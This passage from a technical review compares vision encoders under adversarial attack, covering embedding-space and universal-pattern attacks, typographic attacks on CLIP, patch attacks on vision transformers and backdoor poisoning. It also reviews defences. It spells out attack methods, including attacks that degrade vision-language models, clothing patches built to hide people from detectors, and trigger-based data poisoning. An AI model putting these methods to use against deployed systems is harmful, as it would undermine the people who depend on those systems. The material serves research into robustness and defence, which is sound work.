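| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 0.3% |

On ImageNet, four SSL encoders kept more accuracy than the supervised one and three kept less, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that SSL models are consistently more robust. Measured by the share of clean accuracy lost, SimCLR does slightly better than the supervised encoder (53% against 55%), but its clean accuracy was also seven points lower. DINO ties with the supervised encoder on this measure, and SwAV is still worse.

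The averages also make all eight encoders look safer than they are, partly because one of the 34 attacks changes only a single pixel and barely affects any of them. With PGD at a limit of 1, none kept more than 1.5% accuracy. The training methods do differ when the changes are very faint, but the differences disappear well below the limits of 3 to 10 levels that most of the attacks described below use.

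SSL encoders did better than the supervised one when Çağatan and colleagues trained linear probes for other classification datasets. Under attack, the supervised encoder's average accuracy was 31.2%, while the SSL encoders' averages ranged from 32.4% to 40.3%. The SSL encoders had only a small advantage in segmentation. With frozen encoders on the Pascal VOC dataset, they scored 18.8 to 20.5 under attack and the supervised encoder scored 16.5, though all had scored above 74 without the attack. Three SSL encoders did worse than the supervised one at detecting people, but all seven did better on COCO, a larger detection dataset, with SimCLR only slightly ahead. The paper suggests that attacks on segmentation and detection mainly exploit the network added to the encoder, but it used different attacks for each task, so comparing the results can't confirm this.

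Fine-tuning makes the ranking even less stable. The paper reports that fine-tuning considerably narrows the gap between SSL and supervised encoders, but in one of its tests the ranking reversed. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder was the best of the eight with a linear probe (42.8%) and the worst after fine-tuning (62.3%), while SwAV went from worst (19.4%) to best (79.9%). Someone choosing an encoder to fine-tune would therefore learn little from robustness scores measured with the encoder frozen.

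### Which training choices helped

Robustness improved most clearly across MoCo's three versions. Averaged over all the attacks, the first lost 71% of its clean accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute this to the multi-layer projection head added in the second version and the prediction layer added in the third. The versions also differ in other ways, including augmentations and batch size, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause.

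BYOL offers a cleaner test, because its developers released variants trained with fewer augmentations. Those variants lost 46% to 48% of their accuracy to universal patterns, compared with 39% for the standard model. The difference was smaller for attacks tailored to each image, at 60% compared with 56%. These results mildly support the first half of Li and colleagues' conjecture, that invariance to altered views helps against adversarial examples. Training MoCo v3 for ten times as long made almost no difference.

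Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer of similar size raised DINO's average under attack from 34.2% to 41.7% but lowered MoCo v3's from 40.5% to 28.5%. Whether a transformer helps seems to depend on how it was trained.

### Attacking the embedding instead of the task

An ordinary attack on a classifier uses the classifier's error to decide how to change the image, so the attacker needs access to the classifier or a good imitation of it. When the classifier is built on a public encoder, the attacker can download the encoder and doesn't need the classifier. The attacker then searches for a small change to the image that makes its embedding as dissimilar as possible to the original one. GARD uses the same search to repair backdoored models.

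A linear probe trained on dog photographs learns which region of the embedding space dogs occupy. The altered photograph still looks like a dog to a person, but its embedding has moved elsewhere, and the embedding is the probe's only input. A segmentation head or search index that uses the same encoder has the same problem. The attack makes a wrong answer likely but doesn't let the attacker choose which one. A variant that moves the embedding towards a chosen point gives the attacker more control.

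In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with attacks designed for one task. They trained a classifier and a segmentation head on the frozen small version of DINOv2, and altered images by about 2.5 levels out of 255 on average.

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
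| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| The classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| The segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| The encoder's class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| The encoder's patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |

An attack on the patch tokens damaged each task nearly as much as an attack designed for that task. By contrast, the classifier still labeled two in five images correctly under the attack on the segmentation head.

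The adversarial images also caused failures on other tasks. In a test of image search, DINOv2's score fell from 82.1 to 0.6, and the score of its largest version, which has over a billion parameters, fell from 85.2 to 7.4. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on an ImageNet test set fell from 56% to 0.03%.

The same encoder, DINOv2, had coped well with ordinary image damage, with a classification accuracy of 95.8% after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. Good results of this kind are therefore not evidence that an encoder can resist an attacker. This matters for DINOv3 because published adversarial tests seem to go no further than DINOv2. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of image forgery, found that DINOv3 beat earlier methods on noisy, blurred or compressed images, but DINOv2 also withstands all of these changes.

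Vision-language models inherit this weakness from their encoders, as they do backdoors. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, with images altered to disrupt its SigLIP encoder. They did not need to run the much larger language model. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 76.9% to 41.6%, and the model captioned a picture of three dogs beside a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions held up better, at 76.0%, though guessing would get about half of them right.

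The rest of the system still affects how much damage an attack does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD. Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

### What an attacker needs to know

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know the encoder but only some details of how its user adapted it. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, varying the dataset, the number of added layers, and whether the encoder stayed frozen. They targeted each classifier in turn with adversarial images crafted on the others that shared its encoder, for about 20,000 pairings. They also tried a "backbone attack",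 which requires only the encoder and alters each image to move its embedding away from its original position.

The attack weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the user had fine-tuned the encoder, and second most when the attacker didn't know the dataset. The number of added layers hardly mattered. The backbone attack was more effective than almost all the attacks that used imitation classifiers, and it came close to attacks with full access to the target. In a separate test with a SwAV encoder, having the encoder's weights was on average at least as useful as knowing the whole training recipe without the weights.

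Success rates varied widely by dataset, with averages for individual encoders ranging from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10, 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, 44% to 50% on pet breeds and 25% to 50% on flowers. These figures combine different attacks and count every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the classifier might have made on the clean image. Some of the highest rates came from old encoders trained to colour in greyscale pictures, which may be poor at classification.

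The paper also claims to beat a strong black-box attack, but it allowed that attack only ten queries per image. The attack, called Square, tries random changes and keeps those that work. Arakelyan and colleagues themselves say that attacks of this type usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. If a service limits queries, an attacker has good reason to prefer the encoder, but the experiment doesn't show how well a black-box attack would do with many more queries.

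### One pattern for every image

The attacks above compute a new change for each image. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvEncoder, which computes a single pattern that works on most images. A small generator network learns to produce a pattern that moves embeddings away from their original positions. Without labels, the generator can't be trained directly to change a classifier's answer, so a second loss term rewards changes to fine texture, which neural networks rely on heavily. The pattern can be either a faint change to the whole image, limited to 10 levels out of 255, or a visible patch covering 3% of it.

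Tests of the attack used ResNet-18 encoders from fourteen training methods. The attacker knew neither the pre-training data nor the downstream task. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the faint pattern fooled classifiers 67% to 83% of the time and the patch 91% to 95%, averaged over eight combinations of attacker data and task. In a search for traffic signs with a SimCLR encoder, the patch cut the retrieval score from 88.5 to 13.6.

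The results also give little support for a general ranking of training methods, because the order changes with the training dataset and between studies. SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, was the easiest of the fourteen to fool with the faint pattern when trained on CIFAR-10 (88%) and the hardest when trained on ImageNet (67%). Zhou and colleagues name SimCLR among the more robust methods, but Çağatan and colleagues found it the weakest of their eight encoders on average.

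### From one encoder to another

Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found that adversarial images made on one rarely fooled another, with no clear pattern to when they did. Such transfer was more likely between small and large versions from the same family, but even there it often failed. If transfer were common, using a less popular encoder would offer little protection.

AdvEncoder's pattern transferred much better. On traffic signs, a pattern made from one ImageNet encoder fooled classifiers built on that encoder 64% to 74% of the time, and classifiers built on encoders from other training methods 52% to 74% of the time. All of those encoders were ResNet-18 networks, which probably helped the pattern transfer.

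*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents dSVA, an attack that trains a generator to disturb the internal features of two encoders at once: DINO, which captures overall shape, and MAE, which captures local texture. The resulting images fooled twelve other classifiers with quite different designs 41% to 97% of the time. Against every classifier, using both encoders worked better than using either alone.

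The results probably disagree in part because a change optimised for one image on one network exploits quirks of that network, while a generator trained on many images must exploit weaknesses that are more widely shared. The limits also differed, with Wu and colleagues allowing changes of up to 10 levels. Transfer is too unpredictable for developers to rely on it failing.

### Whether fine-tuning breaks the attack

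Users who fine-tune an encoder no longer have the same weights as the attacker. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, a classifier on the frozen DINOv2 encoder had 0.2% accuracy on adversarial images crafted with the public model. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on the same images was 92.4%. It was only 10.4% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer resources, training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. MAE showed a similar pattern, with 87.3% accuracy after full fine-tuning and 15.6% with LoRA.

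Zhou and colleagues reported the opposite, that AdvEncoder still worked very well after full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned on ten categories at a time, which may change the weights less than training on all of ImageNet does. The type of attack may matter more. Çağatan and colleagues found that an encoder's weakness to universal patterns before fine-tuning strongly predicted its weakness afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.88), but the correlation for image-specific attacks was only 0.12. The attackers in that study had access to the fine-tuned model, so it didn't test quite the same thing, but its findings fit both results. Full fine-tuning seems to protect well against image-specific attacks made on the public encoder, but much less against a universal pattern or a patch.

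### Written words that override the picture

A typographic attack fools CLIP with written text and can be done with pen and paper. In the best-known demonstration, from 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attacker needs no access to the encoder, and the added text is plainly visible.

The weakness comes from the same training that makes CLIP useful, which rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption. Words in a picture often appear in its caption too, so CLIP learned to read, and it gives a written word much the same embedding as the thing it names. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes one possible explanation, that CLIP has "multimodal neurons", which respond to a concept in any form. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free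 Concept Localization* (2026) cites tests showing that vision-language models that use CLIP's encoder have the same weakness.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two earlier defences against this problem. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with misleading words and then averages the new weights with the old, and Defense-Prefix adds a learned token before each class name. More recent work looks for the parts of the encoder that process text in images. Attention in a transformer layer runs in several parallel units called heads, and some of them specialise in text. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds these heads and suppresses them without fine-tuning.

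Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find them without labels. They first break each head's output down into a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active for any image. For each feature *c* they collect the *N* images that activate it and compute the average similarity of their CLIP embeddings:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)$$

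A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the pictures that activate it resemble each other, while a feature for a particular string of letters scores low because the pictures that activate it have only those letters in common. A second measure uses ordinary images with text added at a known place, and compares how much the features respond to the text patches with how much they respond to the rest of the image.

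The defence moves attention from the image patches to the class token in the heads that these measures identify. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of typographic attacks, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general image classification by at most about 1%. A refined version reduces this loss further by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text.

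Losing the ability to read text is a further drawback. A system that classifies animals doesn't need that ability, but one that reads road signs or documents does, so its defence can't simply ignore the words.

### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training, the standard defence against small pixel changes, normally uses labels to decide what counts as a successful attack. In SSL, the attack used in training instead increases the contrastive loss by making an altered view hard to match with its partner. Çağatan and colleagues report in a review that this approach long performed worse than supervised adversarial training. They write that one group blamed the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning and closed the gap by varying their strength during training.

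Since training an encoder this way from scratch is very expensive, later methods start from a finished one. DeACL trains a robust copy $f_R$ of an ordinary encoder *f* by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}), f_R(x)\big)$$

where *d* measures how far apart two embeddings are. The first term keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, and the second keeps an altered image close to its original. The weight γ balances them.

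FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024 for CLIP, achieves both aims with one loss term. It finds the small change to an image that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the old encoder's embedding of the clean image, and trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. The search includes the unchanged image, so a small loss also means that clean images keep roughly their old embeddings. Classifiers and language models built for the original CLIP can then use the new encoder without retraining.

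Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested whether DeACL's protection extends beyond classification, the only task on which others had tried it. They fine-tuned a DINO transformer on ImageNet images and trained linear heads for each task. One attack targeted the embedding and the other the task's own output, both with a limit of 8 levels. Each cell gives the ordinary encoder's score, then the robust one's.

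| Task | Clean images | Attack on the embedding | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| Classification, STL10 | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |

The abstract's claim that such fine-tuning significantly degrades both clean and robust performance on other tasks is too negative. Clean scores fell, by as much as nine points on CityScapes, but resistance to the embedding attack improved on every task, including depth estimation, where the error under attack fell from 1.28 to 0.92. The fine-tuning did not protect against attacks on the task itself, even for classification. The one exception was STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, the dataset used for the fine-tuning.

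DeACL helps a lot against an attacker who knows only the public encoder and so has to attack the embedding, but an attacker who has the downstream head gets past it. Other attackers fall between these two because they train an imitation head, as Arakelyan and colleagues did. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not test DeACL against this kind of attacker.

Training on faint changes also doesn't protect an encoder against patches. When Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained a SimCLR encoder, AdvEncoder's patch worked as well as before. Its faint pattern became slightly less effective, but regained its effectiveness once they strengthened it.

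### Filtering the image first

Users who can't retrain an encoder can still process images before encoding them. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested an old printing technique, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, on DINOv2 in *Dithering Defense*. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which disrupts the attacker's pattern but keeps the picture's overall look. They compared it with many alternatives under PGD and under SIA, a stronger attack designed to survive such processing. The limit was 3 levels.

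| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Horizontal flip | 94.8% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Three-level dithering | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Three-level dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |
| Strong noise removal by a diffusion model | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Plain PGD images are fragile. Mirroring alone restored almost a third of DINOv2's classification accuracy and raised the image search score from 0.5 to 82.0. SIA images still worked after mirroring and compression. Blur accounts for most of the benefit of the combined defence, and dithering adds about ten points against SIA.

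On PaliGemma, the combined defence raised accuracy on open-ended questions under SIA from 32.7% to 61.7%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.1% to 66.9%, which is a large loss for a product that is seldom attacked.

Belousov and colleagues report that dithering remained effective in a harder test, against an attacker who knows about the processing and approximates its effect while computing the attack. The attack they describe imitates the reduction in colour levels but not the blur, though blur is easier to calculate exactly. Because blur provides so much of the protection, an attack that accounts for both steps would test the defence more fairly.

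## Patches and attention in vision transformers

Attention reaches across the whole image, which helps explain why vision transformers work well despite some kinds of damage and why attackers can exploit a very small area.

### How attention weighs patches

A 224×224-pixel image split into 16×16-pixel patches has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The class token brings the number of tokens to 197. Each attention head computes three vectors from every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update token *i*, the head compares its query with the key of every token *j*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

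$$Z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(Z_{im})}, \qquad u_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The layer combines the results *u* from all its heads and adds them to the token's previous vector.

If all 197 scores are equal, each token gets 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If one patch scores 6 higher than the rest, its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 196), or about 67%. A patch that scores 6 lower than the rest gets about 0.001%. A patch can therefore receive almost no attention, or more than all the other tokens combined. A patch has the same key whichever token the head is updating, so a key that matches many queries draws attention from across the image.

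The small filters of a convolutional network spread a patch's influence only gradually from layer to layer. ResNet-50 also averages its final 7×7 grid of positions, which tends to dilute a disturbance in any one of them.

### Are transformers harder to fool?

Early reports that transformers withstood adversarial examples better than convolutional networks often compared networks of very different sizes. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) points out that some compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that has 86 million. The paper instead compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.8%, against 76.9% for ResNet-50).

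Bai and colleagues first used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with changes limited to about a quarter of a colour level. DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At a limit of 4 levels, both fell to zero. They then trained both networks on adversarial examples and repeated the test at 4 levels.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
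|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual activation (ReLU) | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's activation (GELU) | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 35.5% |

An activation is a simple function that a network applies between its main operations. Two examples are ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and GELU, which is smooth. Swapping one for the other removed the transformer's whole advantage, so attention can't have been the source of it.

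The two training recipes still differed in other ways. ResNet-50 failed to train with DeiT's optimiser, and DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a short attack, rising to about 44% when the researchers introduced its image augmentations gradually. The experiment shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer of this size when each has a recipe that suits it. The mixed results for SSL encoders fit this, since replacing a ResNet with a transformer helped DINO and hurt MoCo v3.

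Transformers kept an advantage on images that are unusual but not adversarial. When each network was trained with its default recipe, DeiT-S scored 9.0 points higher than ResNet-50 on naturally difficult photographs and 4.7 points higher on pictures with altered textures. Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage mainly to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) responded to that explanation and called for the comparison to be re-examined.

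Model size and training data may matter more than the choice between the two designs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on images with geometric masks, pasted objects, noise and style changes. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13.4-point drop in failure rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point drop. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the 3.2-point drop partly reflects model size. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, even though some other models were trained on about 155 times as many images.

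Zimmerli and colleagues use the term "adversarial robustness" in their title, but their tests are closer to tests of robustness to natural damage. This is why DINOv2 can lead this ranking and still lose all its accuracy under PGD attacks.

In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap conclude that transformers handle natural corruption better than convolutional networks but are just as vulnerable to adversarial examples, though in different ways. They also describe a weakness that pixel-based tests can miss. Any image can be expressed as a sum of waves, and the phase of each wave sets where its light and dark bands fall. Small changes to the phases reduced transformers' accuracy much more than ResNets', probably because phase carries much of the information about overall shape.

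### Transfer between the two families

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that the two designs are often vulnerable to different images. They made adversarial examples on one ImageNet network, limiting changes to about 16 colour levels, and tested them on others. BiT is a family of large ResNets trained on more data than usual. Each figure is the highest success rate among three attacks.

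| Images made on | Fooled ViT-L/16 | Fooled ResNet-152 | Fooled BiT-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 86.7% | 55.3% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | 18.7% | – |

Attacks transferred more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. They also often failed to transfer between models of the same type. Images made on a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512×512-pixel inputs fooled ViT-B/16 only 28.0% of the time, and those made on BiT-50 fooled a larger BiT network 24.9% of the time.

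Low transfer suggests a defence in which a system holds one network of each kind and picks one at random for every image. An image made on the transformer alone would fool it every time and the BiT network 26.3% of the time, for an average of 63%. Mahmood and colleagues showed that an attacker who has both sets of weights can do better. Their attack, SAGA, follows a combined gradient,

$$G = \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

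where $L_k$ and $L_v$ are the errors of the convolutional network and the transformer, the two α terms balance them, and $\phi_v$ is a map of how much attention each part of the image gets. SAGA succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet.

The random choice did raise accuracy on ImageNet by 32 percentage points against an attacker who could only send queries, up to 10,000 per image. But a developer who combines two public encoders has to assume that attackers can download both.

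Later attacks also improved transfer from a single transformer, and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes three of them. Pay No Attention leaves out the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights, so the change to the image depends less on the particular network. Token Gradient Regularization evens out gradients that vary greatly between tokens. The third attack, from *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), makes a prediction from the class token at every layer, so one network acts as an ensemble.

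dSVA has succeeded against classifiers of quite different designs, so the low transfer rates of 2021 are a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve now.

### Changing a single patch

The attacks described so far alter the whole image slightly. A patch attack changes a small area as much as the attacker likes, so a person can usually see it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared patch attacks with natural damage to the same patches. They trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small and tested only images that both networks classified correctly. They damaged patches with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, at full strength. To attack a patch, they optimised its pixels over 10,000 steps to make the right answer less likely.

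| Change to the image | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Natural damage to 96 patches | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural damage to all 196 | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |

A single adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled the transformer far more often than natural damage to half the image did. The attack worked about equally well on the transformer wherever the patch was. On the ResNets it worked best near the centre, even when the main object was in a corner, probably because central pixels influence more of the network.

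*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that picks the image patch that receives the most total attention in the fifth layer. The attack then changes that patch's pixels to increase both the classification error and the attention the patch receives. These two aims can conflict, so the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that would reduce the error. With this step, the attack lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%, compared with 63.5% when it simply added the two aims.

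Choosing the patch carefully made little difference. In a version of the attack that used only the classification error, DeiT-S kept 6.25% accuracy when the attacker picked the most attended patch and 7.41% when the attacker picked one at random. ResNet-50 kept 24.0% under the selection method that worked best against it. The gap between the larger networks was much smaller in this version, with DeiT-B keeping 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 keeping 22.6%.

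Fu and colleagues then limited how far each pixel in the patch could change.

| Largest change, out of 255 | ResNet-50 accuracy | DeiT-S accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| 32 | 35.2% | 45.8% |
| 128 | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| No limit | 24.0% | 6.3% |

The number of altered pixels had a similar effect. DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 when the attacker could change about 25 of the patch's 256 pixels, and worse when the attacker could change about 200. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to weak or sparse changes and less robust to strong, dense ones.

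Gu and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first half of that conclusion. With a faint patch, limited to about 8 levels, they fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 only 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found the transformer more robust at the same limit, but they used released networks that had been trained with different recipes, and they counted images the networks misclassified even without an attack. Gu and colleagues avoided both problems, so their comparison better isolates the effect of architecture.

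Training can also greatly change a network's resistance to patches. Bai and colleagues tried a weaker attack that draws its patches from a library of textures and covers up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which mixes pieces of training images, raised its accuracy under the attack to 49.1%.

### Is attention to blame?

Gu and colleagues argue that attention causes both halves of their result, because it can ignore a patch of noise but an attacker can design a patch that draws it. Their attention maps show this. They also located the pixel to which each network's prediction was most sensitive. It lay inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50, compared with about 0.5% for a patch chosen at random. The adversarial patch therefore contains the transformer's most sensitive pixel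 far more often than chance would predict, but still in a minority of images.

Attention maps can be misleading explanations. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments on language models in which researchers moved attention to quite different words and the output hardly changed. Comparisons with other architectures are better evidence of why ViTs are vulnerable to adversarial patches. MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches as a ViT does but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. Unrestricted attention between all patches therefore seems to be the main cause of the weakness, since cutting an image into patches is not enough to create it.

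This suggests a simple repair, which Gu and colleagues call Smoothed Attention. It divides every score by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before computing the weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(Z_{im}/T)}$$

With *T* = 2, the patch whose score was 6 higher than the rest gets 9% of the attention instead of 67%. Gu and colleagues report better resistance to adversarial patches with little loss of clean accuracy. Swin gained almost nothing, as expected if its windows already prevent one patch from dominating. An attacker who can raise the patch's lead from 6 to 12 restores its 67% share, so smoothing makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

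Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, restrict attention with a network that selects which tokens to process in each layer and passes the rest on unchanged. They report that, without adversarial training, it was on average 27% more robust than DeiT across twelve attacks on a 100-category version of ImageNet. It also needed about a third less computation when it processed half the tokens. However, a yes-or-no selection gives an attack no smooth gradient to follow, which alone can make a network look robust. The gain is convincing only if the attacks replace the selection step with a smooth approximation.

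### Patches outside the laboratory

An attacker who prints a patch can't control exactly where it falls on the network's grid. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by a single pixel, its success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to about 0.3%. Moving it by 16 pixels, so that it lined up with the next input patch, reduced the rate to about 8%. They call the patch highly effective after the 16-pixel shift, but that description fits DeiT-tiny, where the success rate was about 29%, better than DeiT-small.

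Misalignment matters less when the attacker plans for it. Adversarial patches optimised for a random position, where they overlapped several of the network's own patches, still fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) aimed to remove the need for alignment. But Gu and colleagues' patches hardly transferred to other images or networks. That would limit a patch worn on a jacket, which has to work in every frame a camera records.

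In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) designed patches for clothing. They fine-tuned four transformers to tell whether a picture contained a person, and optimised a patch to hide the person. During optimisation they randomly rotated, resized and brightened the patch and added creases like those in fabric.

| Encoder | Pre-training | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
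| ViT-B/16 | Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 40.0% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 65.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 66.4% |
| DINO | Self-supervised | 99.97% |

The patches took up 30% to 60% of the image, and the experiment didn't include a plain patch of the same size for comparison, so some of the failures may be due to covering the person up. DINOv3's result is especially hard to interpret because it already missed 31% of the people in one clean test but has a listed clean accuracy of 94.2% in another.

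Cools and colleagues conclude that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. However, they report separate optimisation runs for each transformer, so their evidence shows that the technique works on transformers too, not that one patch fools both kinds of network. They tested patches only digitally and leave printed patches, with real changes in lighting and viewing angle, to future work. These success rates therefore don't measure how well a jacket printed with a patch would hide anyone from a camera.

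### Attacking attention across the image

Silva and colleagues attack attention with a faint change to the whole image, limited to 2 levels out of 255. Their task-agnostic attack compares the attention weights in the last layer before and after the change. For one head with *N* patches, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} A^{\text{clean}}_{rc}\, A^{\text{adv}}_{rc}$$

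where $A_{rc}$ is the weight that patch *r* gives to patch *c*. The sum is large when both versions concentrate on the same patches. Because the weights in each row always add up to one, attention that leaves the important patches has to go to others. The full attack adds a second term that moves the embedding away from its original position.

| Attack on ImageNet-type photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
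|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Embedding only | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| PGD, using the correct labels | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Disturbing attention alone breaks most classifications, but it adds at most half a point to the embedding attack on these two networks. Silva and colleagues found it more useful against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on details in particular parts of the image.

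An attacker can also ignore attention and alter an image to move its embedding towards a chosen target. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) did this to a transformer that grades diabetic eye disease. They altered each photograph so that its embedding resembled that of a photograph with a different grade. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 5%, and about three quarters of the images received the target's grade.

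Allowing pixel changes five times as large made almost no difference, so even the smaller limit was more than enough for the attack. The paper argues that transformer embeddings lack real medical meaning. But it doesn't compare them with a convolutional network, and such networks are vulnerable to similar attacks, so the result is not evidence of a flaw specific to attention.

### Backdoors in transformers

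Backdoors designed for convolutional networks work on transformers too. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) added triggers to less than 10% of the images in three labelled training sets and relabelled those images as the target class. A small square trigger succeeded 96.5% to 98.5% of the time on a ViT and 94.3% to 97.2% on ResNet-18. WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on both. The networks were all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and fine-tuning them on the poisoned data was enough to plant the backdoor.

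*Megatron* (2024) cites evidence that attacks developed for convolutional networks work relatively poorly on transformers. The attack behind that claim builds on a method that keeps the original labels, whereas Doan and colleagues changed the labels. This difference probably explains why the two findings disagree.

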